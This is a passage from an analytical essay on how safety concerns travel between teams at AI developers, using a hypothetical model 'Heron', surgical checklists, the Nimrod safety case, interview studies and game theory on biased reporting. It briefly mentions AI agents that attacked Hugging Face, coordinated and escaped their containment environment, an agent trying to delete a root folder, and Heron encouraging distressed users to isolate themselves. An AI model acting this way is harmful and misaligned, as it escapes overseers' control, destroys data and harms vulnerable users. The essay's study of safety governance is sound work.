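The system card probably has the most readers outside the company, including customers, journalists, regulators and rival developers. It is less useful to the safety team, which knew most of the contents before publication. It is only partly a boundary object between the developer and the public, because outsiders can interpret it as they like but usually have no hand in writing it and cannot send it back for more detail. They also have less leverage than Grinnell's collectors, who could stop supplying specimens.

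Writing for outsiders affects what goes into a document. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had on their websites by July 2025. They searched each company's site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and worked from the top 25 results. The documents were 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research documents. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority and makes some arrangements seem natural.

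The companies described safety as a responsibility they shared with users, governments and civil society. They were much less clear about who would be held responsible for harm. They supported some regulation, but Anthropic wanted it to be as "surgical" as possible and Google warned governments against hasty changes to liability law. In these ways, the companies presented safety as a continuing process that nobody could complete before deployment.

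De and colleagues started from a suspicion of corporate language about safety, and one of them coded most of the collection alone, so other readers might judge the same passages differently. Blog posts also serve a different purpose from system cards, and neither shows what teams write to each other in private. But vagueness about responsibility could cause problems inside a company too. If Heron's system card includes the sentence "we will continue to monitor attempted break-ins", the safety team may assume that product staff will read the support tickets, while product staff may assume that the safety team has an automated monitor. Both teams may be satisfied with the wording even though neither has been assigned the monitoring.

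### Checklists in the laboratory and in surgery

A launch checklist is a standardised form that lists the work other teams must finish before the launch date, so product staff usually have the most reason to maintain it. It can fail when people learn to fill it in without doing the work, or when they do exactly what it requires and miss a danger it doesn't list.

A well-designed form can help people notice problems. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to build a boundary object for AI teams. They first interviewed eight practitioners, who all preferred a development plan broken into stages to a plain description. They then built a web tool with a block for each stage, such as preparing the data or training the model. A developer describes the plan in the blocks, and colleagues in less technical roles answer a set of questions about each one. In the full version, GPT-4 also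 invents people the product might affect and simulates their reactions.

Wu and colleagues tested the tool with 18 other practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers wrote plans for products based on real AI incidents, and the product managers and designers separately looked for harmful design choices. Every team used the full tool, a simpler version without the invented people, and a Google document with Microsoft's table for describing harms.

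| Tool | Average number of harmful choices found | Median likelihood of harm, on a scale of 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Google document with harm table | 1.9 | 2 |
| Simpler version | 3.7 | 3 |
| Full version | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. They found no significant difference in severity, so the tool helped people find more harms, and more likely ones, but not more severe ones. The simpler version is the better test of a shared structure, because the further rise to 5.6 may have come more from GPT-4's suggestions than from communication between colleagues. Two participants also worried about the accuracy of the simulated people.

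The test also removed most of what makes cooperation hard. Team members did not know each other, the reviewers never discussed their findings with the developer, and nobody had a launch to protect. One designer said afterwards that they hadn't considered who in their organisation would want such a tool. Listing 5.6 problems doesn't show that a team would fix any of them.

Evidence on the effects of checklists is much better in surgery than in AI development, although operations are far more alike than model releases. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports on a 19-item checklist introduced at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. Surgical teams paused to confirm certain facts aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The death rate fell from 1.5%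 among the 3,733 patients treated before the change to 0.8% among the 3,955 treated afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

Ontario later introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

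The most popular explanation is that many Ontario hospitals filled in the form without following the practice it was meant to support. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued this in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial on the Ontario study. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but a completed form does not prove that anyone stopped to listen. In the eight-hospital study, local leaders trained the staff and observers recorded what the teams did. Even there, the share of patients who received all six basic safety measures that researchers tracked rose only from about 34% to 57%.

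Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, without randomly assigned controls. Other improvements at the eight hospitals, or the staff's knowledge that researchers were watching, could therefore have exaggerated the benefit there. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, which left less room for improvement. Three months may also have been too short for new habits to form.

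The margin of error in the Ontario study runs from a cut of about 20% in the odds of death to a slight increase, so a modest benefit is possible but a halving is very unlikely. Poor use of the checklist probably explains some of the gap between the two studies, but they cannot show how much because the Ontario researchers did not watch the operations.

Where the surgical checklist worked, it did so by getting people to talk. If Heron's launch checklist has a box marked "evaluations complete", a product manager can tick it alone. If the product manager and the tester must both confirm which filters were on during the tests, they have to speak to each other, and one of them may mention the web browser. People can still rush these conversations, so a company would need to observe some of them to find out whether the checklist works.

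### Safety cases and the Nimrod

The safety case comes from safety-critical industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about its use for frontier AI "nascent". A safety case, unlike a checklist, has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. For Heron, the argument might be that customers cannot use the model to break into servers because filters stop the known attacks and staff detect and suspend anyone who looks for new ones, with tests supporting both claims. Each team can then see which part of the argument depends on its work.

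In September 2026 OpenAI published the post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni described a programme of safety cases as part of their jobs there, so safety staff did at least some of this work. A safety case for training has to cover a model that does not fully exist yet. The people writing it can use tests of earlier checkpoints and predictions about what further training will add, but they also need to state which result would undermine the argument and require the run to stop.

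Such a document has no settled form, so early drafts are closer to Lee's boundary negotiating artifacts than to the museum's forms. For example, a draft may depend on the research team testing a checkpoint every week. If the research team hasn't agreed to that, the draft will start a negotiation between the two teams over computing time.

The best-known criticism of safety cases is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a type of maritime patrol aircraft that had been in service for almost 40 years, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the safety case would have revealed the danger of fire and prevented the loss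 of the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. They treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented the job as finished although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Neither the ministry's project team nor its independent adviser stopped it.

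This looks uncomfortably like successful cooperation without consensus. The manufacturer could treat the document as work to deliver under a contract and the ministry could treat it as a requirement to meet, and neither had to ask how the other saw it. The difference may be that somebody at the Berkeley museum used the contents. A biologist studying a specimen there would notice if it was badly labelled, but hardly anyone at the ministry seems to have relied on the hazard list being right in their daily work.

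Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Tim Kelly of the University of York had already described similar faults in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), including documents that nobody uses and arguments that engineers put together to justify a finished design. Haddon-Cave, who drew on Kelly's article, wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer and have the people who run the system write them. He preferred the name "risk cases". The defenders see the Nimrod as an example of an organisation doing this work badly. They add that staff can follow fixed rules just as thoughtlessly, and that fixed rules do not require anyone to explain why the system is safe.

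Their reply is reasonable, but it could excuse any failure, because any safety case that missed a danger can be called a poor one. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People assigned to show that a system is safe, she argued, tend to look for evidence that it is. Some defenders of safety cases have changed the method in response. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that people writing a safety case search for "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. Neither side has a comparison as large as the surgical studies, so both argue mostly from individual accidents and judgements about how people behave.

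An AI developer could quickly repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod. If three earlier models caused no serious harm, staff may start Heron's safety case already believing that Heron is safe. An outside reviewer would help only if the reviewer can get answers, since the Nimrod also had an independent adviser and the mistake was still made. Giving the safety case to someone who needs it for their own work may be more effective. If the security engineer has to build Heron's sandbox from the safety case's account of what the model can do, the engineer is more likely to notice that an ability is missing while there is still time to ask about it.

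## People who carry concerns from one team to another

A security engineer who finds a gap in Heron's safety case has to ask somebody about it. The person who ran the tests may have moved on to another model, and may not see why the engineer needs the answer by Friday for work on a sandbox. Developers therefore rely on brokers, who carry concerns between teams, as well as on documents. Few brokers have that job title. A broker may be an evaluation researcher who used to work on products, or a designer who has become interested in harm to users.

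### From a finding to a changed product

Suppose evaluation staff simulate 200 long conversations between Heron and users in distress. In 12 of them, after about forty messages, Heron stops suggesting that the user talk to friends or a doctor and starts agreeing that nobody else understands them. It never does this in short conversations. A safety researcher who spent two years on the product team offers to tell that team about the finding.

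A broker first has to learn each team's terms, what it measures and when it plans. The broker in this example knows that another model played the distressed users, so the rate among real people could be higher or lower. The broker also knows that the product team has a target for how long people talk to Heron, and that the team settles next quarter's work in the first week of the month. Someone who didn't know this might raise a problem with long conversations in the second week, after the plans are settled, with people whose bonuses depend on conversation length.

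The next step is to choose whom to approach. The head of product can make the decision but hears about forty problems a week. The manager of the chat feature can change the service but not the model. An analyst can change neither, but prepares the figures that the head of product reads every Monday, so it may be worth convincing the analyst first.

The broker then restates the finding and connects it to a goal the listener already has. The feature manager has promised to reduce third-month cancellations, so the broker might point out that users who rely on Heron during a bad period often cancel afterwards, or that their families cancel for them. The claim has to be true, because if the analyst checks and finds no such pattern, the manager will take the broker's next warning less seriously.

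Finally, the broker follows up. The manager agrees to act, and three weeks later somebody closes the task because Heron now displays a helpline number. The broker asks for the same 200 conversations to be run again, and Heron still encourages the user to withdraw in 11 of them. If nobody had rechecked, the company would have considered the concern settled.

### How practitioners do it, and what it costs them

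The most detailed evidence on this work comes from two interview studies, neither of which concerns catastrophic risk. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 practitioners, and on five workshops. In total, 23 people from 17 companies took part, including data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers. All of them had worked with other professions on fairness, which is roughly whether an AI system serves different groups of people equally well. The study appeared in June 2023, a few months before the first safety frameworks, so the people carrying concerns between teams could not cite one.

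Two years later, for *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who called themselves advocates for responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy and similar harms. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers and already trusted them. The other six worked elsewhere and reported very similar difficulties. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Another six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight raised the subject when it was relevant to their ordinary work.

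Deng and colleagues call what their participants did "bridging work". The participants taught coworkers about fairness, applied abstract guidelines to particular products, and tried to reconcile the incompatible measures that different professions used. Where companies gave them little time or money, they also "piggybacked" on things their coworkers already had to do or already respected. For example, they attached fairness work to privacy assessments, or expressed a concern as a number because engineers expected one.

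The advocates interviewed by Duran and colleagues carefully chose the messenger and the format. If a leader cared most about customer feedback, one advocate would find out who usually supplied it and have that person present the concern. Another used a table that rates each activity as "crawl", "walk" or "run", because executives knew the format. When the executives saw fifty rows, all red and all at "crawl", they asked to get to "walk", and the advocate could tell them how long that would take and how many staff it would need.

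Some advocates avoided the term "responsible AI" because it annoyed the people whose help they needed. They talked about good design instead, or asked a team to imagine three things going wrong within a year and explain how it would prevent them. One showed a product team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails already protected against harm. Where a review committee could stop a launch, advocates could invoke a rule, but many tried other methods first. They also found it useful to write a page about the team's own product, because general guidance led to many questions and a sympathetic manager needed something to show more senior managers.

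Restating a concern can also fail for reasons the broker does not control. One advocate, who had grown up in East Africa, told an executive that customers cared about responsible AI and that the company should too. The executive kept returning to race and took the presentation as a claim that the technology was racist. The advocate had already refined the business case with their own managers, so a lack of preparation doesn't explain the failure.

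Neither study tested whether these tactics work. Both relied on what the brokers remembered, and an advocate may credit a presentation for a change that management had already planned. The samples also favour people who persisted. Of the 42 people who responded to Deng and colleagues' second round of recruitment, 19 answered the scheduling email and six took part. The studies are better evidence of what brokers try and how the work affects them.

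Advocates did much of this work on top of a full-time job. A machine-learning engineer in the earlier study used spare time to write material to teach colleagues about fairness. Duran and colleagues heard from people worn out by preparing plans and asking for resources, then being repeatedly refused. One said leaders claimed to love responsible AI but left it out of the objectives the company used to judge staff. None of the advocates had formal training in negotiation.

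One person who carries concerns between teams now works mostly with colleagues who already care about the risks, because dealing with the others was draining. That is sensible for the individual but bad for the company, since the teams least interested in a risk will then hear the least about it.

People who carry concerns between teams face further risks when they also deal with outsiders. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, while OpenAI cites a breach of trust.

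### What a restatement leaves out

The safety team's original concern was that Heron encourages some people in distress to withdraw from those who could help them. Suppose the broker takes this concern to three more groups and restates it for each.

For the company's lawyers, the concern becomes "Heron may expose us to claims from vulnerable users and their families". This version leaves out people who would never sue, people who live where a claim would fail, and any harm that nobody could trace to a conversation. In response, the lawyers might propose an on-screen warning, an age check and new terms of service. They may also ask staff to discuss the matter only with the legal team, which could keep the research team from seeing the transcripts it needs to change the model.

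The broker tells the communications staff that a journalist with a free account could get Heron to tell a widower to stop calling his daughter. This vivid example probably gets the quickest response. But it leaves out how common the problem is and how it builds up over forty messages, most of which would look harmless in a screenshot. The natural remedy is to block the most quotable sentences and prepare a statement. Interest may fade once the launch has passed without bad press.

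For the engineers, the concern becomes "Heron's answers get worse in long conversations". This version is closest to the cause and may lead to further training on long conversations. But it leaves out who gets hurt and how badly, so the fault goes into the same queue as slow replies and broken links. If one conversation in a thousand is long and involves a user in distress, and 6% of those fail, then about 60 of a million daily conversations fail, far too few to show up in an average quality score. The affected users may even rate Heron highly, because it agrees with them.

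The French sociologist Michel Callon used "translation" more broadly, to mean the work of winning allies. His account helps explain why restating a concern can change a project as well as the wording of the concern. *Some Elements of a Sociology of Translation* (1986) describes three researchers who hoped to restore the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany with a method they had seen in Japan.

The researchers in Callon's study began by defining the problem so that everyone else needed their answer, which Callon calls problematisation. Fishermen wanted a lasting income and other scientists wanted knowledge, and the researchers argued that both depended on whether scallop larvae in the bay would attach themselves to collectors. They then gave each group reasons to stay with the project, tried to weaken competing ties (interessement), and bargained with each group over its role (enrolment).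 They also relied on a few representatives to stand for many (mobilisation). A handful of delegates agreed on behalf of the fishermen, and a small sample of larvae represented all the scallops in the bay.

The alliance did not last. In later trials few larvae attached themselves, and one Christmas Eve fishermen harvested the scallops that the researchers had been protecting. The fishermen's delegates had agreed to wait, but many fishermen preferred an immediate catch.

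A broker at an AI developer can make the same mistake. The manager of the chat feature may agree to a fix on behalf of engineers who have never heard of it and will drop it when the deadline gets close. Winning the manager over by appealing to concern about cancellations also turns the broker's project into one about reducing cancellations. If those fall while Heron goes on isolating people, the manager will have little reason to continue.

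*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes a similar pressure across a whole occupation. It draws on interviews with "ethics owners", its term for the people whom technology companies had made responsible for ethics. These people had to answer outside critics while working within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that the most talented people rise and can be trusted to solve problems (meritocracy), that problems have technical solutions (technological solutionism), and that the market should decide what is worth doing (market fundamentalism). Ethics owners could get further with proposals that suited these beliefs. The engineers' version of the Heron concern is a request for a technical fix, and the lawyers' version expresses the harm as a financial cost. A proposal to withdraw a popular feature would not suit any of the three beliefs.

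Participants in the study by Deng and colleagues also feared that piggybacking might compromise their values in the long run. A broker could reply that the concern in its original form had changed nothing, and that a fix made for the wrong reason still protects people. That is a good answer as long as the listener's goal aligns with users' interests. But when the only effective remedy would make the listener miss their target, restating the concern in terms of that target gives them no reason to adopt it, and someone with the authority to decide needs to hear the concern as the safety team first expressed it.

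The broker can limit the damage with little effort by attaching the original sentence and a few transcripts to every version. It also helps to agree early that the company will judge any remedy by rerunning the same 200 conversations. The lawyers' warning, the communications staff's filter and the engineers' training would then all have to pass the same test for the original harm.

### Central teams, embedded staff and part-time champions

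A company can put its brokers in a central safety team, embed safety staff in product and research teams, or ask ordinary employees to act as part-time champions. No public study appears to have compared these three arrangements at frontier developers, so the table is mostly inferred from who manages whom. For part-time champions, it also draws on the interviews with volunteers.

| Arrangement | Access to information | Independence | Career incentives |
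|---|---|---|---|
| Central safety team | Covers every model, but often late and through other teams' summaries | Strongest, since its own managers can support an objection | Staff advance through safety work, which may reward finding problems more than fixing them |
| Embedded safety staff | Early and detailed on one product or training run, weaker on the rest | Depends on who sets their pay and targets | They share in the team's success, so an objection may cost them too |
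| Part-time champions | Whatever their ordinary job lets them see | Weak, since their usual manager can take the time back | Little credit for work that competes with their main duties |

Suppose the product team decides that the next version of Heron will remember users between days, so that one conversation can last for months. An embedded researcher would hear this at a planning meeting, before anyone had written the code, and might connect it with the 12 failures. A champion there might also see the connection but would probably lack the time and computing budget to run new tests. The central team has both but may not learn of the feature until it reaches the launch checklist.

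Objecting, however, is easier for a central team than for the researcher. A researcher whose bonus depends on the launch date has to oppose the people they eat lunch with, and their own manager can overrule them. A central team avoids these problems but may get less cooperation afterwards. One advocate told Duran and colleagues about a colleague who warned that a change would upset "the RAI people", and wondered how the two sides could become allies instead of hiding from each other.

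The obvious compromise is to place safety staff in product teams but let the safety team set their pay, targets and promotion. They would hear about plans early and could object without risking their pay or promotion. The product team might still treat them as inspectors and hold the important conversations elsewhere, so the compromise depends on how useful they are in ordinary work. If they help to fix small faults, the team will probably tell them about new ones.

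Using champions takes the fewest resources of any way to reach many teams, and champions are a good source of early questions. The interviews suggest that companies can exhaust them quickly. Champions are also a poor choice for any task that requires one person to refuse something, because they still answer to the manager who wanted it approved.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and moved responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. Other outlets repeated the report, and OpenAI denied it.

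An OpenAI spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). According to the statement, leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier version and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web kept its original article below the denial, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

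The dissolution therefore remains unconfirmed, and the repeated stories are not separate evidence for it. The two sides agree that different senior people now lead on different subjects, and they may be describing the same arrangement if the "existing teams" are part of the safety organisation. The comparison above depends on who manages those leaders. If they answer to a head of safety, they still belong to a central function, whatever its name, but if they answer to the managers of product or research teams, OpenAI has moved towards embedded staff.

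In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left. Chen (2026) also described a single executive in charge of both in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI named Jain in its August statement but did not say whom she reported to. If she reports to an executive who is also responsible for research, a safety leader's objection to a training run would go to someone responsible for that run.

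The Italian outlet TecnoAndroid reported in *OpenAI, addii ai vertici e team sciolti* ("OpenAI, executive departures and dissolved teams") that the company's reason for the change was to build safety and research more directly into model development. Early reports also said OpenAI wanted to "streamline" before selling shares to the public. That explanation deserves less weight because it came with the account that OpenAI disputes.

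There is a reasonable case for the change even if the Financial Times was right. As The Next Web acknowledged, a central team can be some distance from the models, and its warnings can be filed and forgotten. Moving specialists closer to the engineers could give them earlier access. Having a central team evidently did not make safety work at OpenAI easy to follow. In 2025, before any of these changes, a former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

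The critics mainly worry that no single team would see the whole picture. The Next Web pointed out that regulators, reporters and staff could hold a named team to account for its judgements. It placed the report in a series that began when OpenAI disbanded its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes another case, in which seven employees moved to other teams. The Next Web quoted Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, as saying that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He made much the same complaint publicly when he left, so his remark may not be about the 2026 changes.

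The worry that no one will see the whole picture has some substance, because dangerous behaviour does not always fit within one subject. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated with one another and left the environment meant to contain them. A cyber specialist might study the break-in and assume that someone else was looking into the coordination and the escape. Three leaders who each cover a different subject need someone to pass concerns between them, which OpenAI says is Jain's role.

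Frequent changes of leadership probably make it harder to carry concerns from one team to another. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, its Head of Preparedness, in mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng then oversaw the work until Weng left the company and Candela moved to recruiting, which left the team without a permanent head. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months before he moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Each new head of Preparedness needed time to learn how other teams planned and to earn their trust.

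In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, which could equally have come from the Preparedness specialists, the security staff or an executive who had read about Hugging Face. Supporters can cite the slowdown as proof that warnings still reached somebody with the power to act, but that remains unconfirmed.

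## Deadlines, targets and who bears the cost of delay

Teams at a pragmatic boundary can agree on what a test showed and still want the company to do different things about it, because their interests differ. A small calculation shows how large this disagreement can be.

### A launch worth 1 and a harm worth 50

Suppose that launching Heron is worth 1 unit to its developer but might cause one serious harm, which would lose the developer 50 units. If p is the chance of harm, the launch is worth 1 − 50p on average. The company as a whole should therefore launch if p is below 1/50, or 2%.

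Now suppose that managers give the product team all the credit for the launch but only a tenth of the blame for the harm. The product team's balance is 1 − 5p, so it gains from launching if the risk is below 20%. The safety team gets a tenth of the credit and all of the blame. Its balance is 0.1 − 50p, so it gains only if the risk is below 0.2%.

| Chance of harm | Company | Product team | Safety team |
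|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.95 | +0.995 | +0.05 |
| 1% | +0.5 | +0.95 | −0.4 |
| 5% | −1.5 | +0.75 | −2.4 |
| 25% | −11.5 | −0.25 | −12.4 |

When everyone estimates the risk at 1%, a launch would benefit the company, but the safety team opposes it. If new tests raised everyone's estimate to 5%, the launch would hurt the company, but the product team would still support it and the safety team would still oppose it.

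The level of risk at which a team would stop depends on the ratio between its share of the benefit and its share of the harm. A team with a tenth of each would stop at 2%, as the company should, so it can make good decisions without bearing the full loss of 50. Equal shares are hard to arrange because a launch bonus is paid within months, the harm may come after the manager has changed jobs, and a bonus cannot fall below zero.

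The usual choice is between launching now and launching later. Suppose another month of work on Heron's safeguards would reduce the launch's value by 5% and cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The company would lose 0.05 in launch value and avoid 0.25 in expected harm, so it should wait. The product team would lose the same 0.05 but avoid only 0.025, so it would rather launch now. The safety team would lose only 0.005 and avoid 0.25, so it would rather wait.

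Competition can change whether a delay is in the company's interest. If a rival were about to release a similar model, a month's delay might cost 30% of the launch's value instead of 5%. The company would then lose more by waiting than it saved, and its executives would side with the product team even if they counted all the harm.

The 50 covers only what the developer would pay. If the harm cost people outside the company another 450 and the launch did not benefit them, the limit for everyone combined would be 1/500, or 0.2%. This matches the safety team's limit, so a team that looks too cautious to shareholders could still be right from the public's point of view.

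These figures are invented, and people care about more than the credit their managers give them. A product manager may worry about a possible harm, and a safety researcher who owns company shares gains from a successful launch.

### How a conflict of interest blurs a report

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows the chance of harm. In practice, the safety team usually knows more about it than the people who decide, and those people may discount its warnings because they know it prefers caution. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much information can be communicated in such a situation. Its application to AI developers here is only illustrative, since nobody appears to have tested the result inside one.

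They describe a game in which a sender learns a number and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Sending a message does not itself change either side's payoff, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true. Here the safety team is the sender and the head of product is the receiver. Heron's risk is a point on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The head of product chooses a level of caution on the same scale, from an immediate launch at 0 to cancellation at 1.

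The head of product wants the level of caution to match the risk. The safety team wants a level higher than that by a fixed amount b, called the sender's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level chosen and the level it wanted, so doubling the difference quadruples the loss.

If the bias is 0.1 and the head of product believes every figure, a safety team that finds a risk of 0.4 will report 0.5 to get the caution it wants. If the head of product expects this and subtracts 0.1, the team has a reason to report 0.6, and so on, so exact figures lose their meaning. A vague message can keep its meaning because the team can exaggerate only by moving to the next message up, which may bring more caution than it wants.

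With two messages, "low" and "high", let t be the risk at which the team switches from one to the other. The head of product answers each message with the middle of its range, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". A team that finds a risk of exactly t must be indifferent between the messages, so the caution it wants, t + b, has to lie halfway between the two answers:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

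With a bias of 0.1, the split between "low" and "high" reports is at a risk of 0.3. A report of "low" leads to a caution level of 0.15, and "high" leads to 0.65. A team that finds a risk of 0.29 wants a caution level of 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to say "high".

In *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Wolitzky (2024) applies the same condition to any number of messages. Each range is then 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the first has length L, their total length is NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be greater than zero, N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

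The table shows the largest number of messages that can work at each of three levels of bias. The last column gives the typical distance (the root mean square) between the true risk and the level of caution the head of product chooses.

| Bias | Distinct messages | Ranges of risk | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.18, 0.18 to 0.51, 0.51 to 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.18 |
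| 0.25 or more | None | The head of product learns nothing and chooses 0.5 | 0.29 |

The range of risk each message covers widens towards the top of the scale. A team known to favour caution can therefore give fairly precise reassurance but only vague warnings, which is a problem when the company most needs precise warnings. With a bias of 0.04, the most serious message covers about half of the scale.

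The pattern reverses if the sender wants less caution than the receiver, as in Dean's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2017). A research team that wants to continue a training run would be believable when it reported trouble. Its reassurances would be less informative, because at a bias of 0.1 a report of "low" risk would cover everything from 0 to 0.7.

Vague reports benefit neither side. The receiver allows for the sender's bias, so caution still matches risk on average, but both sides do better when reports can distinguish more levels of risk. A worse outcome is always possible, even when both sides want the same thing. If the head of product ignores every report, the safety team has no reason to write a careful one, and if the reports are careless, the head of product is right to ignore them. Two teams that have stopped trusting each other could get stuck in this pattern.

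The game assumes a single report about a single number, but a sender can convey more when there are two things to compare. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to sell either one. The seller cannot credibly praise both, but has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A safety team that wants the same amount of extra caution for every feature could likewise be credible when it says that Heron's web browsing is riskier than its memory.

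People also tend to be more open than the game predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, cite laboratory experiments in which human senders revealed less as interests diverged, but often more than the theory allows. When they gave the sender's role to eight language models, all eight revealed more than the theory allows, and they usually reported the true number plus the bias. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number, but in a company the reader has to guess it. A head of product who guesses too high will treat an honest report as exaggerated.

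### Evidence that the reader can check

Messages are limited because a sender can make any claim, true or not. A safety team can write "Heron is dangerous" about a harmless model, but it cannot easily produce a working transcript of a break-in that Heron is unable to carry out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

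Suppose the safety team can either prove Heron's risk or stay silent, and the head of product knows that the tests took place. If the team stayed silent whatever it found, the head of product would assume an average risk of 0.5. A team that had found 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 would therefore show its evidence, and the head of product would begin to take silence as a sign of a risk well below 0.5. A team that had found 0.4 would then have a reason to prove it too. The process continues down the scale until silence means that there is almost nothing to report. This happens however large the team's bias is. If the team wanted less caution, the process would run up the scale instead, and the head of product would take silence to mean the worst.

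This is another reason to attach transcripts and settings to a verdict, and for the head of product to have someone rerun a few attempts. But the argument fails if nobody knows whether the team ran the tests, because silence may then mean only that the team had no time. A team that wants to launch could benefit from skipping a test, and a tight deadline would give it an innocent explanation. The company can prevent this by committing to a list of tests before anyone knows the results.

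Forecasts are harder to prove. Even a transcript proving that Heron broke into a server last week cannot prove that another month of training will entrench the habit. Readers can partly check many other claims. An audit that sometimes catches exaggeration discourages it, so these claims should convey more information than they would if exaggerating had no consequences.

In the first example, even perfect evidence would not settle the disagreement about whether to launch. If the safety team proves that the chance of harm is exactly 1%, the product team will still want to launch and the safety team will still object. The proof mainly helps whoever has the authority to decide, if that person considers all of the benefit and all of the harm.

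### What 35 developers at IBM put first

Interviews with AI product developers give some idea of how such costs affect ordinary work. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. All of them built AI agents for purposes such as customer support. These agents use tools and take several steps towards a goal with little supervision. The researchers asked which risks the developers noticed (awareness), which they chose to work on (motivation) and what they were able to do about them (ability). The counts below show how many developers raised a subject, so a low count does not mean the others disagreed.

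The developers mostly noticed risks close to the product. Nineteen mentioned inaccurate results, 16 mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of personal or confidential information. Wider effects on society, such as job losses, were not among their main concerns. Nine said that agents were too new for the company to have established guidance, so they relied on their own judgement. In at least one case the warning came from another team, when cybersecurity staff flagged an agent that was trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything else on a computer.

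When the developers ranked five risks to their own product, they placed a risk higher if it threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 people), its adoption by users (13), its reliability in service (12) or compliance with regulations (11). One developer put off addressing the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

| What discouraged work on a risk | Developers who raised it |
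|---|---|
| Cost of building and maintaining safeguards | 22 |
| Risk lay in another team's component or outside their job | 15 |
| Safeguards would make the agent perform worse | 12 |
| Other business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |

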